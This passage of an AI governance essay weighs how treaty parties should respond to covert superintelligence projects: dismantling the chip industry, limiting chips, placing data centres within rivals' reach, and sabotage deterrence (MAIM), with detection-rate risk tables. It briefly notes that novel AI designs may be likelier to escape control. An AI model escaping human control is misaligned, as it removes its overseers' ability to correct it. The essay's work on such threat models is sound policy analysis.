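But another of his arguments makes this advantage look smaller. He points out that anyone who thinks a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with very few chips should expect that the declared projects could do it much sooner. If the covert project is 14 times slower than a leading company, its two years of work would take that company about 52 days. So if A learns that hidden chips are more dangerous than it thought, it also learns that its own next step is more dangerous. This gives A a reason to slow down, unless the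 covert project is fast because of theft.

### Dismantling the chip industry

A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A wouldn't go further. They could destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, ASML's most advanced machines, and the equipment for building those machines. They could also disperse the engineering teams so that nobody kept the practical knowledge. If the agreement then broke down, the critic estimates, the parties would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge systems again, which would give them time to negotiate another agreement.

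China's experience suggests that the lower end of this range is plausible. Another commenter, citing press reports, said that China had been trying to build its own version of ASML's most advanced machine since about 2019. A team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. If the project met that target, it would have taken about nine years, with state support and a world market for parts. A country starting after a worldwide dismantling would not have that market, though it would know that the machines could be built.

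One Plan A co-author replied that destroying AI chips might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more important. A secret stock of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be about 0.05% of the 200 million that Plan A assumes for early 2029. If everyone else had destroyed their chips, the owner of that stock would have the world's most powerful AI project, and could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms while governments argued about how to restart AI development safely.

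The critic answered that the chips would wear out. If a fifth of the surviving chips failed each year, about 11,000 of the 100,000 would be left after ten years. If the project's algorithms became 10 times more efficient over the same period, the improvement would offset the failures. A 100-fold gain would leave the project with more than ten times its original effective computing power. A careful team could also keep some chips switched off as spares.

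The critic expected other countries to bomb any covert project they found, and also argued that such a project would find it hard to turn a clever AI into power. It would have to build robots, then factories, then weapons, and other countries would notice this in a world without advanced computing and robotics. Under Plan A, the project could instead take over part of a huge existing robot economy. This seems to be the best argument for dismantling, but it fails if a superintelligence can do great harm without much industry, which the critic accepts is possible.

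The economic cost would be enormous. The critic expects the stock market to crash after either Plan A's initial pause or a full dismantling, and guesses that the crash after the pause would be 30% to 50% as large. Another participant thought this underestimated the difference, because investors could hope for the pause to end. The parties would also give up the help of better AI systems in safety research. Whether that loss is acceptable depends largely on whether people can make progress on alignment without those systems.

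### Limiting chips and letting algorithms advance

A less drastic variant would restrict the supply of chips but allow algorithms to improve. The AI Futures Project lists a similar idea, "GPU Arms Control", among the plans it would like someone to work out in detail. Under that plan, countries would limit either the number of AI chips they own or the number they add each year, much as earlier treaties limited weapons.

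Limits on chips would make it harder for the declared projects to outrun a covert one. Suppose the limits cut the parties' research stock from 100 million H100e to 1 million. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would make the declared projects 36 times slower. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would go from 1/200 of their computing power to half, so it would be only about 1.7 times slower than the declared projects. Leaks could easily close that gap. The parties would have to rely on everyone being slow and on finding the covert project before it finished.

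Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. He prefers adding chips partly because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that AI systems designed in new ways are more likely to escape control than larger versions of familiar ones.

### Dry tinder

Adding chips is a problem for a responsive rule because the chips outlast the suspicion that justified them. If A and B raise the pace that way and B turns out to be innocent, the chips are still there when the agreement next comes under strain. Tom Davidson calls them dry tinder. In Forethought's analogy, a city holds off a fire at its gates while building large structures to study and guide the fire, but builds them from flammable wood.

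A commenter on the Forethought essay disputed Davidson's estimates that the extra chips would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, arguing that more chips can't speed up everything. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, more hardware won't shorten the wait.

Suppose a tenth of the work in a year-long intelligence explosion is waiting of this kind. Making the rest 25 times faster would shorten the year to about 50 days, and making it 600 times faster would shorten it to 37 days. Both are far longer than Davidson's estimates of two weeks and less than a day, but the three months of consultation that the naval powers allowed themselves in 1938 would still be too long. In a similar rough example from Kokotajlo, a year's work in 2029 would take perhaps a month in 2033.

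Another commenter doubts that today's AI systems are about to start an intelligence explosion, because they learn deep new skills too slowly. He still worries about chips, because today's systems bring in the money to build data centres, and someone could later discover a more dangerous kind of AI to run in them. If he is right, the parties should limit chips even if they expect superintelligence to be a long way off.

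### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A proposes to address the "dry tinder" problem through mutually assured compute destruction. The US would build new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build new ones in Canada. If the agreement broke down, Chinese troops could enter the sites in Mongolia, and the American staff would presumably destroy the chips to avoid losing them. The reverse would happen in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks this is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, close to Washington.

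The host countries might not agree. When Luisa Rodriguez suggested that Canadians might protest, Kokotajlo answered that the parties could choose somewhere else. He expects several countries to want the data centres for money, influence over AI, or part ownership. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than sovereign states, and he doubts that deliberate vulnerability would necessarily bring stability. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so it might struggle to refuse if China wanted an American data centre shut down over some lesser dispute.

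Electricity is another difficulty. A commenter, citing a chatbot, put the capacity of Mongolia's entire grid at about 2 GW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 130 MW, so 2 GW would run about 1.5 million H100s. One of the plan's authors replied that the new data centres would need new power stations wherever they were, so the parties could build the stations in Mongolia too. This is possible, but it would add cost and time.

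The owners might be harder to persuade than the hosts. If an American government restricts even the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, it is hard to imagine that government letting China switch off the newest American-owned data centres.

Even if both sides accepted the arrangement, they might not use it. Davidson points out that, with chip factories and robots included, using it would destroy most of the physical economy. Kokotajlo replies that the loss should be large, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute. A government would do it only to prevent something worse, and would handle other disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

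Kokotajlo accepts that this leaves a gap. A future American president might announce that companies had found a safe route to superintelligence, and other countries might be worried but not worried enough to wreck their own economies. They would have to hope the safety case was right. He still prefers this to a world without an agreement, because experts would have had years to examine the evidence. He also thinks publishing live records of research in declared data centres would expose a violation much faster than monthly visits by auditors.

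The chip reserves that the two countries would keep in case the deal broke down would also give them different incentives. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the reserves and China has 8%. Destroying everything else would cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. China would therefore be reluctant to carry out its threat, while the United States might be tempted to find a pretext. But if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than before the deal, which is one of Davidson's main worries about Plan A.

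More countries would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's computing power, and China and Europe could agree to race together.

None of this directly stops a covert project. If A discovers one under a mountain in B, destroying B's data centres in Canada punishes B and prevents the project from moving onto a much larger stock of chips, but the hidden chips keep running.

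### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that could work without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they think it would be relatively easy. Hendrycks regards Plan A's destruction of data centres as a special case of MAIM.

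A MIRI researcher distinguishes deterrence by denial, which prevents an action from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty that outweighs the gain. Sabotage works mainly by denial. If A can reliably stop B's project, A doesn't need to speed up to stay ahead of it, and so avoids the danger of building more capable systems. B also has little reason to start a project it expects A to stop.

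But A has to find the project first. Covert projects are designed to be hard to find, unlike the leading companies' giant data centres. If a project needs 14 years and has a 5% chance of being detected each year, it has almost a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed. Even once A has found it, attacking it over a network may be difficult, because a careful team would keep it disconnected. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did reach an isolated Iranian enrichment plant and destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran soon replaced them, so the attack delayed the programme but did not end it.

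An open attack could start a war, and A might be wrong about what it was attacking. If the site turned out to be a frozen-food warehouse, bombing it would be harder to put right than asking to inspect it. An attack may also make the other side more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

A responsive pace also works badly under MAIM. If A speeds up because it suspects B of having a covert project, B may see this as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to stop. B could then attack A's declared data centres, whose locations it knows, while A still doesn't know whether B has any hidden ones. Under a threat of sabotage, A would be much safer raising the pace jointly with B than alone.

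### Which response suits which threat

The table gives the conditions that favour each response. Confidence means the parties' confidence that the declared projects can safely become more capable.

| Response | Size of covert project | Leakage | Detection rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pace and investigate | Too small to catch up soon | Low | Moderate or high | Enough for the present pace |
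| Raise the pace jointly | Medium, so that a faster safe pace keeps it behind | Low | Too low to find it in time | High |
| Halt | Small enough to need a decade or more alone | High, because a halt cuts it off | High | Low |
| Dismantle the chip industry | Very small, because nobody else would have chips | Any | High | Very low |
| Limit chips, let algorithms advance | Small | Low | High | Moderate |
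| Sabotage | Large enough to justify the risk of war | Any | High enough that A has located it | Any |

The detection rate and the confidence in further scaling have to be judged together. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a project with 500,000 H100e. Under a halt, the project would need 14 years to finish, and there would be a 60% chance of catastrophe if it did. The table shows the danger that remains if A halts.

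| Detection rate | Chance that an existing project stays hidden for 14 years | Overall risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 5.9% |
| 11% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

At a detection rate of 11%, scaling would have to carry a risk below 2.3% to be safer than halting, even if it removed all the danger from the covert project. Kokotajlo's estimate of roughly 15% for total catastrophe under Plan A is far higher, though it covers much more than the risk from scaling. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the halt breaks down, which is his main objection to halting. Still, covert projects alone would give A a good reason to scale only if it had a lot of confidence in its safety cases or very little in its inspectors.

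The worst case is when A can't find a large covert project, leakage to it is heavy, and nobody trusts the next safety case. Scaling would help the project, a halt would leave it running, and A can't sabotage something it can't locate. A should first tighten security, which slows the project wherever it is, and use the extra time to look for it.
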